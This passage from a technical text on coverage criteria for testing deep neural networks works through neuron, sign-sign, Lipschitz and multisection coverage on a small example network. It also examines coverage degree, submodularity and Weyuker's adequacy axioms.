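$$\mathcal{R}_{NC} = \{\ \exists y.\ u_{k,i}[y] - v_{k,i}[y] = 0 \ \mid\ 2 \le k \le K-1,\ 1 \le i \le s_k\ \}$$

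For the example network, k is 2 or 3 and i runs from 1 to 3, which gives six formulas. On x1, the neuron $n_{2,2}$ has u = −2 and v = 0. The difference is −2, so x1 does not satisfy the formula for this neuron. On x2 both values are 2, and on x3 both are 0. The difference is 0 in each case, so x2 and x3 satisfy the formula. A tester who prefers the strict rule for active neurons can write $\exists y.\ u_{k,i}[y] > 0$ instead, which x3 does not satisfy for $n_{2,2}$.

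The *satisfaction relation* between a suite and a formula, written $\mathcal{T} \models r$, takes the place of cov. For one input, Sun and colleagues define it as follows:

$$\mathcal{T} \models \exists y.\,e \quad\text{if}\quad e[y \mapsto t] \text{ is true for some } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

The notation $e[y \mapsto t]$ means the expression $e$ with the test $t$ in place of $y$. For two inputs, the suite must contain tests $t_1$ and $t_2$ that make $e$ true when they replace $y$ and $z$. The definition does not state whether $t_1$ and $t_2$ must be different. This does not matter for a formula that requires a sign change between the two inputs, because the same test used twice cannot satisfy it. However, if $t_1$ and $t_2$ could be the same, any single test would satisfy a formula that requires two inputs to have the same value at some neuron.

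On its own, ∃y.e refers to the whole input space, but satisfaction is defined using only the inputs in the suite. Checking a given suite is therefore easy, but deciding whether any suite could satisfy the formula is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

Some objectives from the literature do not fit either account as they stand. In multisection coverage, a criterion that *Testing Deep Neural Networks* restates, the tester divides the range of values that a neuron takes on the training data into m equal sections. A suite covers the neuron if its tests reach every section. Suppose the five inputs are the training data and m is 2. After activation, $n_{2,1}$ has values between 0 and 1, so the sections are the lower and upper halves of that range. The input x3 gives 0.4 and x1 gives 1. Together they cover the neuron, but neither does so alone, so cov(α, t) has no single test case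 t to point to. With three or more sections, a formula about two inputs is not enough either. The remedy is to make each section an objective of its own. For the upper half, the formula is

$$\exists y.\ \big(v_{2,1}[y] - 0.5 \ge 0 \ \wedge\ v_{2,1}[y] - 1 \le 0\big)$$

With this change, a suite that reaches one of a neuron's two sections satisfies one of two objectives, whereas before it did not cover the neuron at all.

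Writing the criteria as formulas allows one search method to work for many of them. DeepConcolic turns each open "there exists" formula into a quantity to maximise. For an inactive neuron, the quantity is the value before activation, multiplied by a constant for the layer because typical values differ between layers. Suppose the suite contains only x1, so that $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$ are open and both have the value −2. Over the five inputs, the average size of the values before activation is 0.66 in layer 2 and 3.72 in layer 3. Dividing by these averages gives about −3.0 for $n_{2,2}$ and −0.5 for $n_{3,2}$. The tool would try $n_{3,2}$ first because its scaled value is closer to activation.

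### Formulas that begin "for all inputs"

The grammar allows ∀ as well as ∃. Sun and colleagues say only that the rules for ∀ are similar, which for one input gives

$$\mathcal{T} \models \forall y.\,e \quad\text{if}\quad e[y \mapsto t] \text{ is true for every } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Adding tests affects the two kinds of formula in opposite ways. The table compares them for the neuron $n_{2,1}$, which has the value 1 on x1 and −1 on x2.

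| Suite | $\exists y.\ u_{2,1}[y] \ge 0$ | $\forall y.\ u_{2,1}[y] \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | not satisfied | satisfied |
| {x1} | satisfied | satisfied |
| {x1, x2} | satisfied | not satisfied |

The empty suite satisfies every "for all" formula because it contains no test on which the formula could fail. Adding tests can make a "for all" formula false or a "there exists" formula true, but not the reverse. If every objective were a "for all" formula, the empty suite would have a coverage degree of 1, and adding tests could only lower it. If a criterion mixed the two kinds, adding tests could raise or lower the degree.

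The two kinds of formula also differ in what they establish about the network. Because x1 satisfies the "there exists" formula, we know that some input activates $n_{2,1}$. The suite {x1, x3, x4, x5} satisfies the "for all" formula, but the formula is false for the network because x2 violates it. A suite can prove a statement about all inputs only if it contains every input, though one counterexample is enough to refute it.

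DeepConcolic's main algorithm would handle "for all" formulas incorrectly, because it removes a requirement from its list as soon as the current suite satisfies it and never checks that requirement again. This is safe for "there exists" formulas. But if the tool started from x1, it would remove $\forall y.\ u_{2,1}[y] \ge 0$ immediately. If it later added x2 for another objective, the final suite would violate that requirement.

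The problem does not arise in the experiments, because all the criteria that Sun and colleagues write out use "there exists". Nor can it arise under the definition of Huang and colleagues, in which an objective needs a single test case that satisfies it. A tester who is interested in a "for all" statement can use its negation as the objective. Here that would be

$$\exists y.\ u_{2,1}[y] < 0$$

which x2 satisfies. The objective now behaves like the others when the suite grows, but satisfying it means that the original statement is false.

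### Lipschitz coverage

Lipschitz coverage, which Sun and colleagues introduce in the same paper, consists entirely of objectives of this kind. The statement to refute is a bound on how fast the network's output can change. A number c is a *Lipschitz constant* of the network function f if, for all inputs y and z,

$$\|f(y) - f(z)\| \le c \cdot \|y - z\|$$

Such a bound would be useful against adversarial examples. Suppose c = 10 under the L∞ distance and each pixel changes by at most 0.01. Then no output can change by more than 0.1, so the label cannot change if the largest output exceeds every other output by more than 0.2.

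The formula in Sun and colleagues' paper has the values of the input layer on the left side instead of the output. Taken literally, it has the same distance on both sides, so any c of at least 1 would be a Lipschitz constant of every network. This is apparently a slip, since Huang and colleagues state the property for the output f(x).

To obtain a finite list of objectives, the tester divides the input space into overlapping regions such that any two inputs within a distance b of each other share at least one region. Each region X gives one objective:

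$$\exists y,z.\ \big(\|f(y)-f(z)\| - c \cdot \|y-z\| > 0\big) \ \wedge\ y,z \in X$$

A pair of inputs satisfies the objective if both lie in X and their outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. With the L∞ distance, this condition reduces to comparisons of linear expressions and so fits the grammar, but with the Euclidean distance it does not fit because it involves squares.

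The example network has no output weights, so we treat the values of layer 3 after activation as its output. Let each input coordinate range from −1 to 1, and take two regions, an upper one where the second coordinate is at least −0.05 and a lower one where it is at most 0.05. The upper region contains x1, x3 and x4, and the lower one contains x2, x3 and x5. In the upper region, the output changes fastest between x1 and x4, from (3, 0, 8) to (1, 1.5, 0). This is a change of 8 over a distance of 0.9, a ratio of about 8.9. In the lower region, the output goes from (0, 12, 8) at x2 to (0, 2.1, 0.5) at x5. This is a change of 9.9 over a distance of 0.9, a ratio of 11.

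| Claimed bound c | Upper region | Lower region | Objectives satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | refuted | refuted | 2 of 2 |
| 10 | not refuted | refuted | 1 of 2 |
| 20 | not refuted | not refuted | 0 of 2 |

The suite is the same in all three rows, so the differences come only from the claim. At c = 5, full coverage means that the claim is false in both regions. Sun and colleagues describe coverage in general as a proxy for confidence in the network's safety. The reverse is true of Lipschitz coverage, because each satisfied objective is a counterexample to the claimed bound. If c really is a Lipschitz constant, no suite can satisfy any of the objectives, so the degree stays at 0.

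However, a degree of 0 does not show that the bound holds. Adding the input (0.1, 0.9) to the suite refutes c = 20 in the upper region, because its output, (3.4, 0, 5.9), differs from the output of x1 by 2.1 while the two inputs are 0.1 apart, a ratio of 21.

Sun and colleagues found a similar gap on a real network. They took 50 MNIST images, treated the surroundings of each as one region, and compared DeepConcolic with random sampling. DeepConcolic looks for a nearby input whose output differs as much as possible from that of the original image. If the ratio is not above c, it keeps the new input and searches for a second one whose output differs as much as possible from that of the first new input. For one image, a million random pairs gave ratios of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. A claimed bound of 5 around that image would be false, but the million random pairs would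 not have disproved it.

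## Coverage degree: the fraction of objectives satisfied

Ideally a suite satisfies every objective on the list, but test generators often stop earlier. DeepConcolic, for example, gives up on an objective when the search for a suitable input exceeds a cost limit. The coverage degree measures how near a suite comes to the ideal. It is the number of objectives that the suite satisfies, divided by the number of all objectives, which Huang and colleagues write in essence as

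$$M(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T}) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in \mathcal{R} : \text{cov}(\alpha, t) \text{ for some } t \in \mathcal{T}\}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, both by Sun and colleagues, use the same fraction with their own covering rules.

For the six neuron objectives of the example network, three small suites have the following degrees.

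| Suite | Neurons still open | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | $n_{2,2}$, $n_{3,2}$ | 4/6 (67%) |
| {x2, x3} | $n_{2,3}$ | 5/6 (83%) |
| {x1, x2} | none | 6/6 (100%) |

The five inputs form ten pairs, five of which reach 6/6. The worst pair, {x2, x5}, reaches only 4/6, no more than x1 alone.

The degrees in the table do not depend on whether a neuron with the value 0 counts as active, but the suite {(0, 0)} has degree 6/6 if it does and 0/6 if it does not. No other single input reaches 6/6. An input (a, b) activates $n_{2,2}$ only if b ≤ 0, and $n_{2,3}$ only if a ≤ b. If both are active, 4a + b is at most 0 and equals 0 only at the origin, but $n_{2,1}$ is active only if 4a + b ≥ 0.

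### Four properties and their proofs

Suppose every objective begins with "there exists" and concerns one test case at a time, as in neuron coverage. Let C(T) be the set of objectives that the suite T satisfies. Then an objective belongs to C(T) exactly when some test in T satisfies it. If the list of objectives is not empty, four properties follow.

- The degree lies between 0 and 1, because C(T) is a subset of $\mathcal{R}$.
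- The empty suite has degree 0, because it contains no test that could satisfy an objective.
- Adding tests never lowers the degree. If T contains all the tests in S, then any test in S that satisfies an objective is also in T, so C(T) contains C(S).
- The gain from a new test never grows as the suite grows. Adding t to S raises the degree by the share of objectives that t satisfies and S does not. If T contains S, then T leaves at most these same objectives open for t, so the gain is no larger.

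This last property is called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. Adding x3 to the empty suite raises the degree by 4/6. Adding it to {x2} raises the degree by only 2/6, since x2 already activates $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$, and adding it to {x1, x2} gains nothing. Submodularity also implies that the degree of the union of two suites is at most the sum of their degrees. For {x1} and {x2}, the sum is 4/6 + 3/6 = 7/6, while the union has degree 6/6. Diminishing returns can fail for objectives that compare two inputs in a suite, because one input may add nothing to the degree until the suite also contains the other.

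Zhu and Hall proposed similar properties as axioms that any degree of adequacy should satisfy. Of the five axioms that Zhu and colleagues list, three hold here by the proofs above: the degree of the empty test set is 0, adding tests never lowers the degree, and returns diminish. A fourth, *convergence*, requires that the degrees of an endless sequence of growing test sets approach the degree of all their tests taken together. Path coverage violates this axiom, but a degree based on a finite list of objectives satisfies it, because some test set in the sequence already satisfies each objective that the tests satisfy together, and there are only finitely many objectives.

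The remaining axiom requires that the exhaustive test set, which contains every possible input, have degree 1. This axiom fails if any objective is infeasible, meaning that no input can satisfy it. If all objectives are feasible, at most $|\mathcal{R}|$ tests are enough to reach degree 1, since the tester can choose one test for each objective.

### Choosing tests greedily

Diminishing returns are useful when a tester has a large pool of test inputs but can use only k of them, for example because people have to check each output. The greedy method repeatedly adds the test with the largest gain until the suite has k tests. The resulting degree is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest degree that any k tests from the pool can reach. This is a classical result about submodular functions.

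Let M* be the highest degree that k tests can reach, and let d be the shortfall, M* minus the current degree of the greedy suite. The best k tests satisfy a share M* of the objectives, so the objectives that they satisfy and the greedy suite does not make up a share of at least d. At least one of the k tests satisfies a share of d/k or more of these open objectives. The greedy method picks a test that gains at least as much, which leaves a shortfall of at most (1 − 1/k)d. The shortfall starts at M*, so after k picks

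$$d \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k M^* \le \frac{M^*}{e}$$

For k = 2 the factor is 1/4, so the greedy suite reaches at least three quarters of the best possible degree. It does better in the example, where four of the five inputs tie for first place with a degree of 4/6. Whichever of these the tester picks, the next pick raises the degree to 6/6.

The greedy method can miss the best pair of tests. Suppose another network has six hidden neurons, A to F, and the pool holds three tests. The first activates A, B and C, the second activates D, E and F, and the third activates A, B, D and E. The greedy method picks the third test first because it activates the most neurons. Either of the other tests then adds only one neuron, so the degree after two tests is 5/6. The first and second tests together would have reached 6/6.

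The guarantee applies only to selection from an existing pool. It does not help a tester find an input for a neuron that no input in the pool activates. It also applies only to the coverage degree, so the greedy suite may reveal fewer than 63% of the errors that another choice of k tests would reveal.

### Which objectives the denominator counts

Dividing by $|\mathcal{R}|$ gives every objective the same weight. The suite {x2, x3} leaves only $n_{2,3}$ open and {x3, x4} leaves only $n_{3,3}$ open, so both have degree 5/6. A tester who cares more about layer 3 could give each of its neurons weight 2 and divide by the total weight, 9. The degrees would then be 8/9 and 7/9. The four properties and the greedy guarantee still hold with positive weights, because the proofs also work with sums of weights in place of counts. The definition does not specify how to choose the weights.

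Huang and colleagues describe *quantitative projection coverage*, which uses weights differently. The tester divides the operating conditions of, say, a self-driving car into classes by weather and landscape, and weights each class by its importance. The dataset must then contain at least as many items in each class as the class's weight. If driving through rain has weight 3, the dataset needs at least three rainy pictures. If the class counts as covered only when the third picture is added, the first two add nothing to coverage and the third earns all the credit, which violates diminishing returns. Giving a third of the credit for each of the first three pictures would restore diminishing returns.

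The choice of layers can change the degree much more than moderate weights do. For neuron coverage, all three papers count only hidden neurons, but they differ on sign-sign (SS) coverage. An SS objective is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs satisfy it if the neuron in the earlier layer is the only one in that layer whose sign differs between them, and the sign of the neuron in the later layer differs too. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* counts all such pairs from the input layer to the output layer. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* counts only pairs of hidden neurons. Huang and colleagues let the user supply the list.

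The example network has two output neurons, so it has 2·3 + 3·3 + 3·2 = 21 pairs if the input and output layers are included, and 9 if only hidden neurons are. Between x2 and x3, only $n_{2,1}$ changes sign in layer 2, while $n_{3,1}$ and $n_{3,3}$ change sign in layer 3. The suite {x2, x3} therefore satisfies two SS objectives, and its coverage degree is 2/21 (about 10%) with all layers or 2/9 (about 22%) with hidden neurons only.

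On real networks the gap is wider. Sun and colleagues report an SS coverage of 99.7% for one of their digit classifiers, which has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. This network has 67·22 + 22·63 = 2,860 pairs of hidden neurons, 784·67 = 52,528 pairs that begin with an input pixel, and 63·10 = 630 pairs that end with an output neuron. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an input neuron cannot change sign, and no test can satisfy a pair that begins with one. If those pairs are counted, coverage cannot exceed (2,860 + 630)/56,018, or about 6%. The experiment must therefore have used a shorter list of pairs than the paper's definition gives.

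Counting only hidden neurons causes a different problem in a network with a single hidden layer. It has no two adjacent hidden layers, so the list of objectives is empty and the degree is 0/0. Assigning a fixed value would not be satisfactory, because every suite would then have the same degree, while Zhu and Hall's axioms require 0 for the empty test set and 1 for the exhaustive one. If the tester stops once every objective is satisfied, the empty suite passes, since there are no objectives to satisfy. It is better to say that the criterion does not apply to such a network.

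### Splitting a neuron

A network's number of neurons can change without changing the function it computes. The following example is not from the literature, but it needs only the weights of the example network.

Suppose we replace $n_{2,3}$ with two copies. Each copy has the same incoming weights as the original, −1 and 1, but half its outgoing weights (0.5, −2.5 and 4.5 instead of 1, −5 and 9). Both copies always have the original's value v, and 0.5v + 0.5v = v, so layer 3 receives the same sums as before and the output is the same on every input. With three copies, each would have a third of the original's outgoing weights.

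| Copies of $n_{2,3}$ | {x1} | {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 5/7 | 7/7 |
| 3 | 6/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Splitting the neuron once lowers the coverage degree of {x2, x3} from 83% to 71%, because the neuron this suite does not cover now counts twice. It raises the degree of {x1} from 67% to 71%, so the two suites tie, and with a third copy {x1} has the higher degree. Splitting does not change a degree of 0% or 100%, because all copies are active on the same inputs.

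Exact copies are an extreme case of an effect that occurs whenever several neurons are active on the same tests. Each neuron counts as a separate objective in the coverage degree, although one test can satisfy them all. A degree of 71% on one network and 83% on another is therefore no evidence that testers examined the second network more thoroughly.

Degrees under different criteria are just as hard to compare. The suite {x1, x2} has a neuron coverage of 6/6, but all three neurons in layer 2 change sign between its two inputs, so it satisfies no SS objective. The suite {x2, x3} has a neuron coverage of 5/6 but satisfies two SS objectives. The suites rank in opposite orders under the two criteria, so no formula that preserves order can convert one degree into the other. Zhu and colleagues report a proof that such conversions do not exist in general, and add that few existing criteria for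 programs can be converted into one another.

### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker proposed eight axioms for stopping rules. To compare neuron coverage with them, we treat it as a stopping rule by calling a suite adequate if its coverage degree is 1. The table gives her results for statement coverage. We derived the entries for neuron coverage from its definition.

| Axiom | Requirement | Statement coverage | Neuron coverage |
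|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has an adequate test set | no | no |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | For some program, an adequate test set omits some inputs | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | An adequate test set stays adequate when it grows | yes | yes |
| Inadequate empty set | The empty set is never adequate | yes | yes |
| Antiextensionality | Some test set is adequate for one program but not for another that computes the same function | yes | yes |
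| General multiple change | Some test set is adequate for one program but not for another that differs only in constants and operators | yes | yes |
| Antidecomposition | Some test set is adequate for a program but not for one of its parts | no | no |
| Anticomposition | Some test set is adequate for each of two programs but not for the two in sequence | no | no |

The two columns agree throughout, which supports the common comparison of neuron coverage with statement coverage.

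Weyuker calls applicability, the requirement that every program have an adequate test set, the most important property. A tester who has executed 80% of a program's branches cannot tell whether the other 20% need better tests or are unreachable by any input. Neuron coverage has the same weakness, since a network can contain a neuron that no input activates. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) redefined an existing family of criteria for programs to make them applicable in this sense.

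Weyuker proves that if a monotonic criterion also requires the program to be correct on every test in the set, then any program with an adequate test set T must be correct on every input. If the program failed on some input t, T ∪ {t} would still be adequate by monotonicity, yet it would contain a test on which the program is wrong. Under such a criterion, no suite would be adequate for a classifier with 97% accuracy. This is a good reason to leave the labels out of the coverage degree and check them with an oracle.

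The general multiple change axiom applies to networks with the same layers but different weights, since weights and biases are constants in the program that evaluates the network. For example, if the bias of $n_{2,1}$ changes from 0 to −5, the neuron's value before activation becomes −4 on x1 and −6 on x2. The suite {x1, x2} then no longer activates it, although the input (1, 1) would, and the degree falls from 6/6 to 5/6. A tester therefore has to recompute the coverage of an old suite after retraining a network.

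Weyuker illustrates antidecomposition with a program that contains a sorting routine but passes it only lists that are already sorted, so tests of the whole program don't adequately test the routine. In a network, the corresponding part would be a block of consecutive layers. A suite that activates all the network's hidden neurons also activates all those in the block, so the block would count as adequately tested under neuron coverage, even though it could receive very different values if developers reused it in another network.

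Under the anticomposition axiom, testing two parts separately can miss their interaction. Path coverage satisfies this axiom because two programs run in sequence can have combinations of branches that the tests of each part do not cover. If one network passes its outputs unchanged to another, the combined network has only the hidden neurons of its two parts, so neuron coverage adds no objectives for the interaction. Criteria that combine neurons from different layers can add such objectives.

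Two years later, in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, Weyuker added axioms (three, according to Zhu and colleagues) to rule out unsuitable notions of adequacy.

- Renaming the variables of a program must not change which test sets are adequate.
- For every number n, some program must need exactly n tests.
- Every adequate test set must execute all feasible statements.

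Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give Gödel adequacy as an example of a criterion that the renaming axiom excludes. Under this criterion, there is always an adequate set with only one test, but renaming variables can change which sets are adequate.

Neuron coverage satisfies the renaming axiom, since reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the fraction. It also satisfies the axiom about n tests, because a network with two hidden layers can be built with n neurons that are each active on a separate interval of a single input. No test activates two of these neurons, but n well-chosen tests activate every neuron in the network. The axiom about statements has little effect on a network, since almost any single test nearly satisfies it.

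### Objections to the axioms

Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, questioned whether the properties are fundamental and whether Weyuker had stated them precisely enough. They repeated her analysis with more consistent definitions and found that the testing strategies tended to do better. Weyuker rejected their arguments in a reply published with the comments. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, showed that several of the eleven properties in the enlarged set depend on one another, which makes them questionable as a set of axioms.

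Zhu and colleagues report a more practical objection from the same period. Critics doubted that the axioms were useful for comparing criteria, because the axioms cannot distinguish most criteria from one another. In the table, for example, neuron coverage has the same entries as statement coverage, even though the two criteria concern quite different things. The entries also do not show which criterion finds more errors.

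Parrish and Zweben formalised the requirement that tests come from the program's domain by declaring a test set inadequate if it contains any test from outside that domain. Zhu and colleagues object that this conflicts with monotonicity, since adding one invalid test could make an adequate set inadequate. They prefer to ignore such tests when measuring adequacy. For a neural network, this would mean computing the coverage degree only from the valid inputs in the suite. Random noise would then not affect the degree, provided the tester can reliably recognise valid inputs.

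### Whether equivalent networks should need different tests

Splitting a neuron shows that neuron coverage satisfies antiextensionality if the tester accepts a degree of 0.8, because {x2, x3} then passes with 5/6 on the original network and fails with 5/7 on the split one. If the tester requires full coverage, splitting is not enough, because it leaves full coverage unchanged, but adding a neuron to layer 2 is. The new neuron's value before activation is a − 1 on the input (a, b), and its outgoing weights are all 0, so it has no influence on the output. The inputs x1 and x2 do not activate it, so the degree of {x1, x2} falls to 6/7 until the tester adds an input such as (1, 0).

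Weyuker defends antiextensionality by arguing that program-based criteria depend primarily on the implementation. This is plausible for written programs. Suppose one program computes the postage with an if-statement and another looks it up in a table with an entry for each weight. Even if both are correct, a tester who does not yet know this has reason to check more weights in the second program, where a typing error could affect only one entry.

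The argument is weaker for learned functions. No programmer wrote the neurons individually, so an open neuron does not mark a possible programming mistake. The structure is still somewhat informative, because the output's slope can change where a neuron switches between active and inactive, and a tester may want inputs on both sides of that boundary. But a second copy of $n_{2,3}$ adds no boundary, and the spare neuron adds one where the output's slope does not change. The lower degrees in these examples therefore do not correspond to any untested behaviour.

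Antiextensionality requires only that *some* equivalent programs need different tests, so it does not require such results. A criterion could satisfy it and still be unaffected by splitting, much as the renaming axiom makes criteria unaffected by the names of variables. For example, the criterion could count neurons as a single objective if their incoming weights and biases are equal up to a positive factor, since such neurons are always active together. The coverage of {x2, x3} on the split network would then return to 5/6. Leaving out neurons whose outgoing weights are all 0 would likewise return the coverage of {x1, x2} to 6/6 on the network with the spare neuron.

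## Objectives on single neurons: the counterpart of statement coverage

The example network, its version with a split neuron and a network with entirely different weights can all run on the same code. For the hidden layers, that code is a short loop:

```
1   for each hidden layer k, in order
2       for each neuron l of layer k
3           u = b[k,l] + weighted sum of the values of layer k-1
4           v[k,l] = u
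5           if u < 0 then
6               v[k,l] = 0
```

Lines 1 to 5 run on every input, and line 6 runs if at least one hidden neuron is inactive. In the example network, this happens on every input except (0, 0), so a single test on any other input achieves full statement coverage (6/6).

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found the same on real networks. They measured line coverage of the Python code used to train and test 15 networks for five tasks. Ten randomly chosen inputs covered every line for every network, and one input was enough for most networks.

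A network's code reads the weights as data, so a fault in what the network has learned is not in any line of code. For example, Pei and colleagues trained the digit classifier LeNet-5 twice, once on the MNIST digits and once on a copy in which 30% of the nines were labeled 1. They found inputs that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. The two networks differ only in their weights, so statement coverage would be identical for both.

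### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead of statements. Let N be the set of neurons, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test:

$$\text{NCov}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in \mathcal{T}\}|}{|N|}$$

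The formula in their paper has "for all" where this one has "for some". Taken literally, it would count only neurons that are active on every test. With t = 0, the suite {x1, x2} would have degree 1/6 instead of 6/6, because only $n_{3,3}$ is active on both inputs, and adding x3 would lower the degree to 0. Elsewhere, their text requires an output above the threshold for at least one input, so "for all" is a misprint.

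With t = 0, the definition agrees with the sign rule of Sun and colleagues except where a value before activation is exactly 0. But Sun and colleagues divide by the number of hidden neurons only, while Pei and colleagues must also include output neurons in the total. They list 402 neurons for a malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 and two output neurons.

### How far the analogy with statements holds

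*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun and colleagues, calls neuron coverage an adaptation of statement coverage, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) calls it a variant. Pei and colleagues compare neurons to statements because a neuron transforms the outputs of earlier neurons, much as a statement transforms the results of earlier statements. They treat a neuron with output 0 like a statement that did not run, because it has no influence on later neurons.

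But the loop above computes inactive neurons too, and "active" only means that the result was large enough. This weakens the main argument for statement coverage, which is that tests cannot reveal a fault in a statement until one of them runs it. Suppose that the weight from the second input to $n_{2,2}$ should be 2 and somebody copying the network typed −2. On x1 = (0, 1) the neuron should have the value 2, but it has −2 and outputs 0, so $n_{3,1}$ receives 3 instead of −11. The test x1 therefore exposes the fault while the faulty neuron is inactive. The argument does hold for the weights on a neuron's outgoing connections. If the weight 6 from $n_{2,2}$ to $n_{3,2}$ were wrong, x1 could not expose the error, because the code multiplies that weight by 0.

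A tester can also read the purpose of a statement, such as adding the surcharge for heavy parcels in the postage program. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with a network whose neurons have labels such as "Nose" and "Red", but concede in a footnote that one cannot always assign a neuron to a particular task. A tester often cannot tell from an open neuron which kind of picture is missing.

They do offer evidence that activation is related to content. In LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons by their count, they compared 100 pairs of digits from the same class with 100 pairs from different classes. Each digit activated about 84 neurons. Pairs from the same class shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and pairs from different classes shared 45.9. Together, two digits from the same class therefore cover about 94 neurons and two from different classes about 121, so using more varied classes raises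 neuron coverage to some extent. Yet even digits from different classes share more than half of their active neurons on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stands for a separate rule.

Neuron coverage also does not require any two neurons to be active in the same test. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car because the neurons for "Nose" and "Red" are both strongly active, and they argue that random tests would hardly ever produce this combination. A picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face cover both neurons separately, so a test suite can reach 100% neuron coverage without including the clown.

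### Scaling by layer and averaging over channels

One threshold for the whole network presupposes that outputs in different layers are of similar size. Where they are not, Pei and colleagues first scale the outputs of each layer to the range from 0 to 1, separately for each input:

$$\text{scaled}(n, x) = \frac{\text{out}(n, x) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here min and max are the smallest and largest outputs in the neuron's layer on x. On x1, layer 3 of the example network has the outputs 3, 0 and 8, which scale to 0.375, 0 and 1. On x3, its outputs are 0.8, 1.2 and 0, which scale to about 0.67, 1 and 0. With t = 0.5, $n_{3,1}$ is therefore inactive on x1, where its output is 3, and active on x3, where its output is 0.8.

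*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) objects to the method because the same scaled value means different things on different inputs. The scaling also gives the strongest neuron in a layer the value 1, however weakly the layer responds. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0.001, 0) produce the same scaled values throughout the example network, although the second input's outputs are a hundred times smaller. If all outputs in a layer are equal, as at the origin, the formula gives 0/0 and the tester needs an extra rule.

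For image classifiers, one must also decide what counts as one neuron. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position of the picture, and the results form another grid, called a feature map or channel. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel on a 5 × 5 picture produces a 3 × 3 feature map with nine values. *DeepTest* (2017), which describes a test generator for self-driving cars, treats the kernel as one neuron and takes the average of its feature map as the output. It scales the outputs by layer and then applies a threshold of 0.2. This convention would explain why LeNet-1 has only 52 neurons even though its input alone has 784 pixels.

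Averaging a feature map can hide a strong local response. If one of nine values is 0.9 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.1 and the neuron stays inactive. If all nine values are 0.25, the neuron is active. Counting each position as a separate neuron would give one active neuron out of nine in the first case and nine out of nine in the second.

Published software follows the averaging convention with small differences. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics* averages each channel over its positions before applying the threshold. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* rescales, averages and then compares the absolute value with the threshold. Taking the absolute value makes no difference for ReLU outputs, but in a layer whose outputs can be negative, it would count a strongly negative value as activation.

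### Thresholds and equivalent weights

With a positive threshold, rescaling the weights can change whether a neuron's output exceeds the threshold, even if the network still computes the same function. The sign rule does not have this problem. On x3, the neuron $n_{2,1}$ has the output 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Doubling its incoming weights from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2 raises this output to 0.8, which is above the threshold. If its outgoing weights are also halved from 2, 3 and −1 to 1, 1.5 and −0.5, layer 3 still receives the same sums (0.8 · 1 = 0.4 · 2, for instance), so the network computes the same function.

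This rescaling works for any ReLU neuron and any positive factor c, because max(0, cu) = c · max(0, u). It multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by c and divides the outgoing weights by c. If a neuron's output is positive on some test, rescaling can therefore make the neuron covered or uncovered at any positive threshold. With t = 0.5, the suite {x1, x2} can have any degree from 0/6 to 6/6 on networks that all compute the same function. With t = 0, its degree is 6/6 on all of these networks, because multiplying an output by a positive factor does not change its sign.

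Scaling by layer does not solve the problem, because it cancels a factor that all neurons in a layer share but not a factor on one neuron. With this scaling, a factor on one neuron can even change the status of other neurons in its layer. On x5, layer 2 has the outputs 0.3, 0.2 and 0, so $n_{2,2}$ has the scaled value 0.67. After the change to $n_{2,1}$, the outputs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the scaled value of $n_{2,2}$ falls to 0.33, although its weights are unchanged.

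| Suite and rule (threshold 0.5) | Original weights | $n_{2,1}$ rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| {x3}, outputs as they are | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| {x5}, outputs scaled by layer | 3/6 | 2/6 |

Splitting a neuron, as in the earlier example, and rescaling both change the coverage degree without changing the network's behaviour. Splitting changes the denominator. Rescaling keeps the same neurons but changes which of them the tests cover.

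### Criteria based on each neuron's range

Ma and colleagues raise a related objection to using a single threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have large outputs that hardly vary, so they exceed the threshold trivially, while others have outputs too small to reach it. They therefore give each neuron its own scale by running the training data through the network and recording the lowest and highest output of every neuron $n$, written $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. The interval between them is the neuron's *major function region*, and everything outside it is the *corner-case region*. The full distribution of each neuron's outputs would be more informative, but they consider that it takes too much computation for large networks.

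They define four coverage degrees on single neurons. (A fifth measure counts combinations of neurons across layers.)

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections. The degree is the number of sections that the tests reach, over all neurons, divided by k · |N|.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two objectives, an output below $\text{low}_n$ and an output above $\text{high}_n$. The degree is the number of objectives satisfied divided by 2 · |N|.
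- *Strong neuron activation coverage* keeps only the objective above $\text{high}_n$ and divides by |N|.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the fraction of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

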